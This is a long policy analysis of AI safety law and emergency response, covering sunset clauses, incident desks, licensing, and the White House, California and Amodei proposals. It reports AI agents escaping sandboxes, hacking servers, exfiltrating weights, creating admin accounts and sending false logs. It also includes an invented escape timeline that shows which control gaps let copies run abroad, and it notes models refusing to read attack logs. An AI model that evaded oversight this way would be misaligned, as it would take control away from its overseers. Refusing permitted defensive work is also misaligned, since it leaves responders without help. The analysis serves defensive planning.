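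An expiry date can end a safety programme that most legislators support. From 2007 the US government required plants that held dangerous chemicals to have security plans, and federal inspectors checked them. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. Senator Rand Paul, who later blocked the AI Emergency Button Act in the same way, objected to a quick vote in the Senate. The programme expired days later, and inspectors lost their authority to enforce the rules.

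The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is closer to AI, shows that a useful law can lapse because of an argument about something else. It protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute, and restored it about six weeks later. During the lapse, a company that found another firm's agents on its servers would have had less legal protection for warning its competitors. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one obstacle to a long-term renewal was political opposition to the cybersecurity agency CISA.

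A special court approves the Section 702 surveillance programme for a year at a time, and that approval can remain valid after the law expires. An AI law could likewise keep existing licence conditions in force until each licence runs out, which would give Congress some time to fix an accidental lapse.

### The chance of surviving several votes

If a safety law has an 80% chance of renewal at each vote, it has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving two votes and about a 51% chance of surviving three. More frequent votes keep the law up to date but create more chances for it to lapse.

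The table illustrates both effects using a trend reported by the think tank IFP. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, has been doubling roughly every seven months.

| Time between votes | Votes needed to last 12 years | Chance of lasting 12 years | Growth in task length between votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 9% | 3.3 times |
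| 3 years | 3 | 51% | 35 times |
| 7 years | 1 | 80% | 4,096 times |

If models can do a day's work when the law passes, they could do about seven weeks' work after three years and about 16 years' work after seven. The trend may slow long before then, but even if task length doubled only every two years, it would grow more than elevenfold in seven.

The 64% figure is correct only if the two votes are independent. If some laws have lasting support and others have none, a law that survives its first vote will probably survive the next, and the chance of surviving both could be as high as 80%. But the chemical security programme shows that a law can lapse despite almost unanimous support. None of the options in the table is good, which suggests that a legislature should not rely on a single date for both updating a law and keeping it in force.

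### The Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to the experimental approach. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

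The bill would give the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for turning what officials learn into permanent policy on overseeing advanced AI. The plan would cover standards, licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware, and the secretary would update it at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years "unless renewed by Congress".

However, only the programme has an expiry date. The duty to take part in it and the ban on releasing systems without doing so would remain law. If the programme ended, a developer could argue that the duty had ended too, because there would be nothing left to join. Read literally, the text could also make every new release above the threshold illegal, because nobody could comply. A court would probably prefer the first reading, since Congress is unlikely to have intended a ban on frontier AI. Adding a sentence to the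 bill that says whether the duty and the ban end with the programme could settle the question.

The threshold has the opposite problem, because it never expires and is hard to change. The secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. At the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI treaty's drafters cite, a model that needed the threshold amount of 10²⁶ FLOP when the law passed would need only about 5 × 10²² seven years later, about a two-thousandth as much.

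Seven years is also a long time to run an experiment on AI. If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the programme would have lasted until September 2032. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI will have automated more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. The yearly plans are therefore more valuable than the final deadline, though Congress could ignore all of them.

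### The Sanders–Casar pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a very different bill on 23 September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated total. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

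After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

The pause would end when the new department is ready rather than on a set date, so it could not lapse while the government was still unprepared. But the department's readiness is poor evidence that the next models will be safe. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. If Congress failed to fund the department, the pause could last for years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, requires the new body to be "up and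 running" but leaves open who would decide when it is. A better condition would also require the department to show an independent reviewer that it can test a frontier model and enforce a refusal.

Another drawback of an open-ended pause in one country is that foreign developers can continue. If building the department took two years, a foreign developer on the seven-month doubling trend could increase its models' task length about elevenfold. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a domestic pause without an international agreement, and the bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in the current Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create* (Cappelletti, 2026).

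An earlier Sanders bill, introduced in March 2026, would make a pause even harder to end. It would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that explicitly lifted the restriction, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. The freeze would therefore continue if Congress did nothing, whereas a temporary safety law would lapse. If Congress had a 20% chance of passing such legislation each year, the freeze would still have about a 51% chance of being in force after three years.

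### Federal laws that override the states for a fixed time

A sunset clause has the opposite of its usual effect in a law that stops states from regulating AI, because the law's expiry restores their power to do so. It matters how long the override lasts and what replaces state laws in the meantime.

In 2025, House Republicans proposed barring states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models or systems. *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* quotes the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Calling the measure temporary was not very reassuring, because developers had been training large language models for less than ten years.

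In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a much shorter override in a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. It would replace the state rules with federal duties. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and hire licensed outside verifiers, under the supervision of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

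The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that most of these federal duties would also end after three years. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers just as the federal protections disappeared. This is a sensible fallback and better than letting the federal duties expire while the override continued. It would still leave a gap if state offices had lost their specialist staff by then.

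Giving so many safeguards the same expiry date means that one failed vote could end them all. If renewal had an 80% chance of passing, there would be a 20% chance of losing the federal testing centre, the verifiers' licences and the reporting rules together. If four safeguards were in separate laws, each with an independent 80% chance of renewal, the chance of losing all four would be only 0.16%, but the chance of losing at least one would rise from 20% to 59%.

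Three years would also provide little evidence. The verifiers' audits would begin a year after the draft became law and continue every six months, so Congress would have about four rounds of results before the last six months, when it would have to decide. The deadline could hurt recruitment too, since an expert who joined CAISI in its second year could not be sure of a job for more than a year or so.

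### Review dates in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no expiry date and relies on regular reviews. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 380-fold in the five years before that first full evaluation.

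The Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models without waiting for these evaluations. The Act gives it this power for five years at a time, and the power renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. By contrast, certificates from outside assessors for high-risk AI systems last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and then need renewal. If nobody acts, the Commission therefore keeps its power while the certificates expire, which is good for safety. The certificates do not cover general-purpose models themselves, so this arrangement would only partly affect frontier developers.

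### Dates, evidence or automatic review

A fixed expiry date is easy to administer, but when progress is fast it can come at the wrong time. Three years might be too long if a new model can break out of most sandboxes, or too short if testers are only halfway through studying the model. Companies can also plan around the date by delaying a disputed release until the law expires or saving their lobbying for the renewal vote.

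An end condition based on evidence responds to what models can do, but someone has to keep measuring their abilities. IFP proposes this kind of rule for the automation of AI research. The government would set thresholds for activities likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. With monthly checks, the length of tasks models can complete would grow by only about 10% between checks. But IFP also finds policymakers poorly equipped to measure these changes, and most of the data belongs to the companies.

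A dangerous ability is much easier to prove than its absence, so evidence is a better basis for imposing a safeguard than for lifting one. A law that required proof of safety before ending a restriction might never end it, while one that required only a few tests that found no danger would end it too easily. Developers would also have a strong reason to train their models to pass whichever test lifted the restriction.

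Automatic review takes staff time, but a missed deadline does not remove any protection. However, a legislature can file the report and do nothing. A review has more force if the regulator must act on it, for example by lowering a threshold within 60 days or publishing its reasons for leaving it unchanged. Automatic review is probably the best of the three methods for technical details that change every few months. It is less suitable for a power to shut companies down, because an agency is unlikely to recommend ending its own power.

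### The case for permanent rules

Cato's main worry about the June draft is that most of its system would wind down after three years, whatever it had achieved. Cato's support for lasting rules is more striking because it generally prefers light regulation. Verification firms have to hire experts and build secure test environments, and developers have to redesign their procedures. Both have less reason to invest if the rules might expire before the investment pays off.

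A permanent law also gives opponents fewer chances to weaken it. Each time a temporary law comes up for renewal, a senator can demand a concession in return for a vote, or delay the renewal over an unrelated dispute. Supporters of a permanent law still have to defend it against repeal, but they do not have to win a new vote every few years.

The main counterargument is that legislatures often neglect permanent laws. The US law on access to stored emails dates from 1986, when people rarely left messages on a server for long. Its text still gives less protection to emails more than 180 days old, even though many people now keep theirs for decades. If Congress fixed a FLOP threshold permanently, it could soon be just as out of date.

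That is a better argument against permanent numerical thresholds than against permanent duties. Frontier developers will need to test their models, report escapes and maintain a working off switch for as long as they build dangerous systems, whatever threshold defines "frontier". The case for an expiry date is strongest for emergency powers over companies, where a lapse mainly limits the government, and weakest for duties that protect the public.

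If Congress will pass a safety law only with an expiry date, it could include a clause that automatically extends the law for another year unless a majority votes to end it. With such a clause, one senator's objection could not have closed the chemical security programme.

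## Connecting the layers in an emergency

Expiry dates work over months or years, but agents can escape in minutes and do serious damage within a day. The layers can only work together that quickly if each finding reaches someone required to act on it. At OpenAI in July, the people leading the response did not know what another team had seen in May. The problem is wider than one company. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

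### What each layer passes on

The table shows one possible way to connect the layers, with suggested deadlines. The "incident desk" is a government office that answers the phone at any hour.

| Output | Who receives it | What they must do | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: the model fails a required test | Licensing office | Suspend the licence for the affected use | 24 hours | The licence suspends itself |
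| Licence: limits on agents, connections and computing power | Developer and data centre | Apply the limits and confirm them in writing | Before the first job | The chips get no allowance |
| Limits on self-copying: too much data is leaving | Developer's duty officer | Isolate the site and count the running copies | 15 minutes | The connection closes |
| Override: someone has ordered a stop | Incident desk and on-site evaluator | Check independently that the system has stopped | 30 minutes | The desk assumes the stop failed and calls the data centre |
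| Incident report: a model has touched an outsider's systems | Incident desk, then the evaluator | Warn likely victims, then retest the model | 6 hours for the warning, 14 days for the retest | The model stays off |
| Facility check: a site misses or refuses an inspection | Licensing office | Halve the site's permitted computing power | 7 days | The next allowance is half the size |
| Sunset clause: a licence is about to expire | Licensing office | Renew or refuse it, using recent tests | 60 days before it expires | The licence ends |

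The last column gives a default because the person who should act may be asleep or reluctant. For its own research, OpenAI is working on a similar default that would end a test if staff don't respond quickly to an alert.

The inspection rule is the weakest connection, because a government that turns inspectors away might also control the site's allowance. The rule would work much better if chips also needed permission from a second country.

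Automatic connections between layers pass on mistakes as well as warnings. A model that causes one false alarm a month would be off for 168 days a year if each alarm suspended its licence for 14 days, but for only six hours a year if each alarm paused the job for half an hour. Quick responses that cause little disruption should therefore be automatic, while a suspension should require a confirmed finding.

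### An invented escape, hour by hour

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer is licensed to test an unreleased model internally, using 500 agents in a sandbox. The model's weights take up one terabyte, and the licence caps the site's outbound data at 10 megabits per second. Once the agents escape the sandbox, they break into two outside servers an hour and send out the weights as fast as the cap allows.

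| Time since escape | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | An agent finds a gap in the network filter and reaches the internet. The developer's monitoring misses it. |
| 3:00 | A cloud provider sees one customer's account trying passwords on hundreds of strangers' servers, and suspends the account. |
| 3:20 | The provider sends the addresses involved to the incident desk, which asks every licensed developer to search its records within 30 minutes. |
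| 3:50 | The developer finds a match. Its duty officer cuts the test from 500 agents to 50 while staff check. |
| 4:10 | Staff confirm the match, isolate the sandbox and stop the test. |
| 4:30 | An official orders the developer to stop every other job that uses the model, for up to three days. |
| 5:00 | The on-site evaluator checks network and power records and confirms that no copy is running there. |
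| 6:00 | The desk warns the owners of eight servers and tells other developers about the gap in the filter. |
| 7:00 | Three of the servers are abroad, so the government tells the countries concerned whose agents were responsible, which addresses to block and when the agents stopped. |
| 24:00 | The developer files a short first report. The licensing office suspends the licence. |
| Day 3 | The emergency order expires, but the suspended licence keeps the model off. |
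| Day 14 | The evaluator finishes retesting the model. |
| Day 21 | The licensing office decides whether to restore the licence. |

The throttle at 3:50 prevents less than one break-in because it lasts only 20 minutes. It is still worth having because the duty officer can use it on suspicion alone.

Identification takes 50 minutes here because the desk can ask every developer at once. It took much longer in July. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store, which a desk could have passed on at once. The provider's call to the desk is a weak point because the state reporting laws apply to developers, so a cloud company would be calling voluntarily.

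Stopping the agents does not make it safe to restart them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment from "threat neutralization" and argues that responders must finish both before relaxing any restrictions. OpenAI's experience supports this. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 message-board folders. In the invented case, staff would spend much of the first two weeks on similar work.

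The retest should give the model another opportunity to escape. Suppose the evaluator plants a new gap in a sealed copy of the sandbox and the model uses it in six of 40 runs, or 15%. At that rate, at least one of 50 agents acting independently is almost certain to try. The licensing office therefore has to assume there will be another attempt. It could refuse the licence, or allow only offline work with an automatic stop and review the results after 90 days. The developer should have to make the case for restarting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, said structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

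### The same escape with different failures

**The evaluator is wrong.** Suppose the evaluator had reported that the model could not escape from a sandbox. When the desk's request arrives, the developer's staff trust the report and spend six extra hours looking for a human intruder. The agents break into about 20 servers instead of eight. The licence conditions based on the report are no help, but the cloud provider's alarm still works because it does not depend on the report. The cap on outbound data also holds if every licence includes one regardless of test results. Afterwards, the licensing office has to recheck every other model that passed the same test.

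**The override works, but detection is four days late.** The cloud provider notices the traffic at hour 99, and the developer stops the agents 70 minutes later, as quickly as before. By then they have broken into about 200 servers. An instant off switch would have prevented only two or three of those break-ins. The outbound cap limits the worst of the harm, because the agents have sent only 45% of the weights and would need another five days to send the rest. At 100 megabits per second, they could have sent the whole model within a day. Records also matter more in this case, because if the provider deletes its traffic logs after three days, investigators lose the beginning of the attack.

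**A copy is running abroad.** This time, engineers have exempted a backup link from the cap. The full weights take a little over two hours to leave at one gigabit per second, and by hour four a copy is running on 16 rented H100 chips in another country. The developer's off switch, the licence and the official order do not work there. Facility checks are unlikely to help either, because even MIRI's strict draft treaty covers only clusters more powerful than 16 H100s.

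The harm now depends on the foreign government and the company renting out the chips. If the warning reaches them at hour seven and the company isolates the machines at hour 14, there is probably still only one copy. If nobody responds for ten days and the copies double every three days, there will be about ten. Investigators also have to check whether the copy sent its weights anywhere else, since Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices.

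| Case | Servers broken into | Weights sent out | What limits the harm | What cannot help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2% | The provider's report, then the override | Facility checks, sunset clauses |
| Evaluator wrong | 20 | 5% | The provider's report and the outbound cap | The evaluation, and conditions based on it |
| Four days late | 200 | 45% | The outbound cap | The override, until someone notices |
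| Copy abroad | 8, plus any the copy attacks | 100% | The foreign warning and the foreign cloud company | The domestic override, order and licence |

Incident reporting matters in all four cases, although it can't stop anything by itself. A government that spent its whole budget on off switches would do well in the original case and badly in the last two.

### Who is in command

Some governments already have emergency plans they could adapt. China's national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The United States has had a plan for major cyberattacks since 2016. A presidential directive that year assigned the pursuit of attackers to the FBI, help for victims to the Department of Homeland Security, and intelligence support to the director of national intelligence.

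Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the draft update of the American plan grades incidents from white (unconfirmed or insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives). A scale based on expected harm could underrate an AI escape in its first hours. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders would probably have chosen white or the next level up. A version for AI incidents should also raise the grade if agents can still reach the internet or if nobody knows how many copies are running.

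Gruetzemacher would match the response to the type of incident. Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. A system that deliberately resists control calls for a planned series of stronger measures, each authorised by officials. This distinction is useful for planning but hard to apply in the first hour. OpenAI's agents were only pursuing a better benchmark score, yet they worked around one obstacle after another. In either case, responders should use the circuit breaker first and determine whether the resistance was deliberate after the agents have stopped.

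American firefighters dealt with a similar command problem in the 1970s, after several agencies had struggled to work together on large fires in California. Under the system they developed, each responder takes orders from one supervisor. When several agencies have authority, their leaders agree on a single plan, and one operations chief carries it out. If they can't agree, the agency mainly responsible for the disputed question normally decides.

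If an AI escapes, the developer's duty officer should be in command until the agents reach an outsider's systems. The head of the incident desk should then set the plan, while the developer's engineers keep operating the switches because they know the system. OpenAI is drawing up its own rules on who may pause a job, isolate a system, coordinate warnings to those affected and approve a restart.

Conflicting orders are dangerous when people have to choose between them on the spot. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. One crew received an automatic warning to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended, as did the other aircraft, and the collision killed 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow the automatic warning.

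The equivalent rule for AI is that an order to stop outranks an order to continue until the person in command lifts the stop order. Police tracing stolen data might want the agents to keep running, while victims want them stopped. Isolating the agents will often satisfy both. Hospitals and other essential services need an exception that lets them switch to a backup first.

Command is harder when the developer can't stop the system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The model's original developer has no control over the agent, which sends the firm false logs while it breaks into hospitals and utilities. The next step would be to ask the data centre's operator to shut the agent down. If the operator refused, the realistic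 route in the United States would be through the courts. Cutting the electricity would be a weak last resort, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases. A government can prepare by drafting court orders in advance, keeping a judge on call and listing who operates each large data centre.

### Scoring the drills

Governments and companies have begun to practise for AI emergencies, mostly through discussion. CISA's first AI exercise with industry lasted four hours and simulated an attack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). A participant in another simulation said there was "no plan, no manual" for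 such crises, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*.

AI companies also rehearse, but some of their preparation is political. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, mainly by educating members of Congress. OpenAI says its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not regard as inevitable. Neither kind of planning shows whether a cloud provider can reach the right engineer outside working hours.

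Nuclear plants offer a better model because their regulator measures how well staff respond. Staff at an American plant must be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes and notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks how often they do both accurately and on time, and it increases its oversight if the rate over two years falls below 90%.

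An AI drill should measure whether the whole chain finishes on time, as well as each step. The invented case needs five quick handovers: from the provider to the desk, from the desk to the developer, from the developer to its off switch, from the official to the other jobs, and from the evaluator back to the desk. If each handover happens on time in 90% of drills, and delays are independent, all five happen on time in only 59%. For the whole chain to finish on time in 90% of drills, each handover has to be on time in about 98%.

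Some drills should come without warning, and some should include a false alarm, so that staff are not rewarded for stopping everything. Others should remove a layer, for instance by giving responders a wrong evaluation or making the duty officer unreachable. Stan notes that California's governor has told state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Those checks would be a natural place to start running these drills.

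### What to build first

A government with little money and no AI law can start within weeks. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Incident desk and contact list | Weeks | Nothing |
| Containment plans and outbound caps at each developer | Weeks to months | The developers' cooperation |
| Joint drills | Three months | The desk and the plans |
| Register of large chip clusters | Six months to start | Sales records |
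| Mandatory reporting and preservation of records | About a year | A law, and the desk to receive reports |
| Emergency stop power, with a judge on call | About a year | A law, the desk and the list of data centres |
| Independent testing | One to two years | Experts, secure test sites and access to models |
| Licensing | Two years or more | A law, testing and reporting |
| Foreign inspections | Many years | The register and an international agreement |

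The desk is cheap to staff. Covering one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about six people once holidays are included. At $150,000 each, they would cost $900,000 a year. The desk also needs an AI model that won't refuse to read attack logs. In July, some models refused to help Hugging Face, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Staff should arrange access to a suitable model before they need it.

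Containment plans can be made early because they don't require understanding the fault. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns in its *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that, before deployment, every system have a short-term plan to cover those weeks. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that governments could introduce circuit breakers now without losing much political support.

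Voluntary measures will not be enough for long, because a company can decline to report or to stop. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, more visibility into companies' internal use of models and a defined government response in place before the next major incident. Legislators should start on the reporting law while officials set up the desk. Colgan and colleagues say current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Early drills would show legislators which powers responders lack.

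Licensing comes late in this order, despite its importance, because a licensing office without testers would have to rely on what developers said about their own models, and its licences would make unexamined models look officially safe. Until the testers are ready, the government could require developers to register their models and report incidents. It could also write a review date into each law as it passes.

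## Comparing the packages on offer

Governments and companies have proposed several packages that contain some of the seven layers. The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies, and California has a set of expert recommendations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a plan for the industry and five principles for legislation. The table lists the main elements of each package, with "None" where a layer isn't among them.

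| | White House accord | California's recommendations | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | An outside auditor checks the company's controls | Auditors test models during training, development and deployment | Testing, audits and embedded evaluators |
| Compute licensing | None | None, but the state could cap AI that improves itself | None, but speed limits on AI that improves itself |
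| Limits on self-copying | Only a general promise to prevent hacking | None | None |
| Human override | None | The state can order a shutdown, and developers must show that they can carry one out | Not among the five principles |
| Incident reporting | To the company's board | To the state, within 48 hours | By the embedded evaluators |
| International facility checks | None | None | Coordination with China, without a method of inspection |
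| Sunset clauses | None | None | None |
| Does it bind anyone? | Not legally | Not until legislators act | Only Anthropic, by its own promise |
| Who checks? | The company, its board and an outside auditor | Auditors with a state licence | METR and other outside teams |
| What follows a breach? | No legal penalty | A shutdown order in an emergency | No legal penalty |

### The White House accord

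President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four levels of control that it asks frontier developers to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
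2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei signed but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

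The fourth level could fix a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an auditor could take such a warning directly to the board. But the directors would still weigh it against the company's commercial interests, and nobody outside the company would have to hear about it.

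Suppose each of the four levels would miss a serious fault one time in ten. If a tenth of those misses have a cause shared by all four levels, such as pressure to release a model, all four miss the fault about one time in 99. Now suppose a public body assigns and pays the auditor, so that the auditor's mistakes are independent of the company's. The three company levels together miss the fault about one time in 93, and the auditor misses a tenth of those cases, so all four levels miss it about one time in 930. This improvement would be cheap because the auditor does the same work in both cases.

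### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety on 18 September. It revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order directed state officials to speed up the two new laws on AI auditors and to consult experts, who had two months to recommend further changes. It did not itself require an off switch (*Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, CBS News, 2026).

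The Governor of California gave the experts four proposals to consider. The first three would require developers to host a verifier on site, have their safety documents checked against standards a verifier considers adequate, and build an off switch that a verifier tests regularly. The fourth would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include events like the Hugging Face attack.

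The results came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main ones. The state, not the companies, would set minimum standards. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would license auditors, consider assigning them to companies, and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees.

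The shorter, 48-hour reporting deadline could have given an official time to ask for testing to be delayed in July. If the new definition covered the Artifactory compromise and the 48 hours ran from its discovery on 4 July, the report would have been due the day before testing resumed. But a quick report achieves little if nobody follows it up, and LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

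The shutdown power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system, so it is a useful backstop where an off switch alone is not. However, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the published summaries don't define an emergency. One workable trigger would be agents reaching an outsider's systems and the developer failing to confirm within an hour that the agents have stopped.

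The cap on self-improvement needs a unit as well. Suppose the state let each developer use a tenth of its computing power for automated AI research. If a developer's computing power doubled every year, the permitted amount would grow eightfold in three years. A cap set at a fixed number of FLOP would avoid that problem but would go out of date as methods improved. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use for this work, which would at least give officials the figures for a yearly review.

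One of the smaller recommendations is for the state to help pay for CalCompute, a public cloud service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. This could encourage companies to buy less thorough audits to save money, since a 10% surcharge would add $500,000 to the price of a $5 million audit. A charge based on developers' revenue would raise the same money without taxing safety checks.

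Legislators still have to turn the recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on reporting and shutdown powers. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Rules that cover development could apply to systems like OpenAI's unreleased research model.

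Two federal proposals overlap with California's. In November three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reports, let the government stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger", and allow states to adopt stricter rules. According to Bureau of AI, an updated FRONTIER Act would guarantee verifiers embedded access and introduce civil penalties for near misses. Those penalties should apply to developers that conceal a near miss, because penalizing the near miss itself would give developers a reason to conceal it.

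### Amodei's plan and five principles

Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this second step would be legally difficult without government help, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

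Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and have outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he expects that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

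Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation in November:

- a duty on developers to assess their models' risks
- tests and audits
- evaluators embedded in each company
- speed limits that keep AI from designing its own successors unaided
- a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole

The first three mainly produce information, and the last two restrict what developers may do. Amodei had already asked in June for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought even more aggressive regulation might be needed later. In a framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged it was more confident in some of its proposals than others.

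In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". This is a good standard for judging such principles. A rule requiring embedded evaluators meets it easily, because anyone can find out whether the evaluators are there and what access they have. A limit on the pace of research is much harder to audit. Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast its own research was accelerating. A law setting such a limit would have to give an auditor the right to report these figures to a regulator, even if the public never saw them.

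### Karpf's objection to industry leaders setting the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the AI industry design its own regulation. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants governments to require of everyone, and that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. He also points out that the government requires the bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent.

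Karpf's most practical argument is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and does similar work for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for a job there, so evaluators will be either outmatched or on their way into the industry. He compares the result to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved false accounts for years.

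Enron is an uncomfortable comparison for the White House accord too, because it had checks at each of the accord's four levels: its own financial controls, internal auditing, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The outside auditor, Andersen, also did some of the internal auditing, and in 2000 it earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. In response, Congress created a body in 2002 to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

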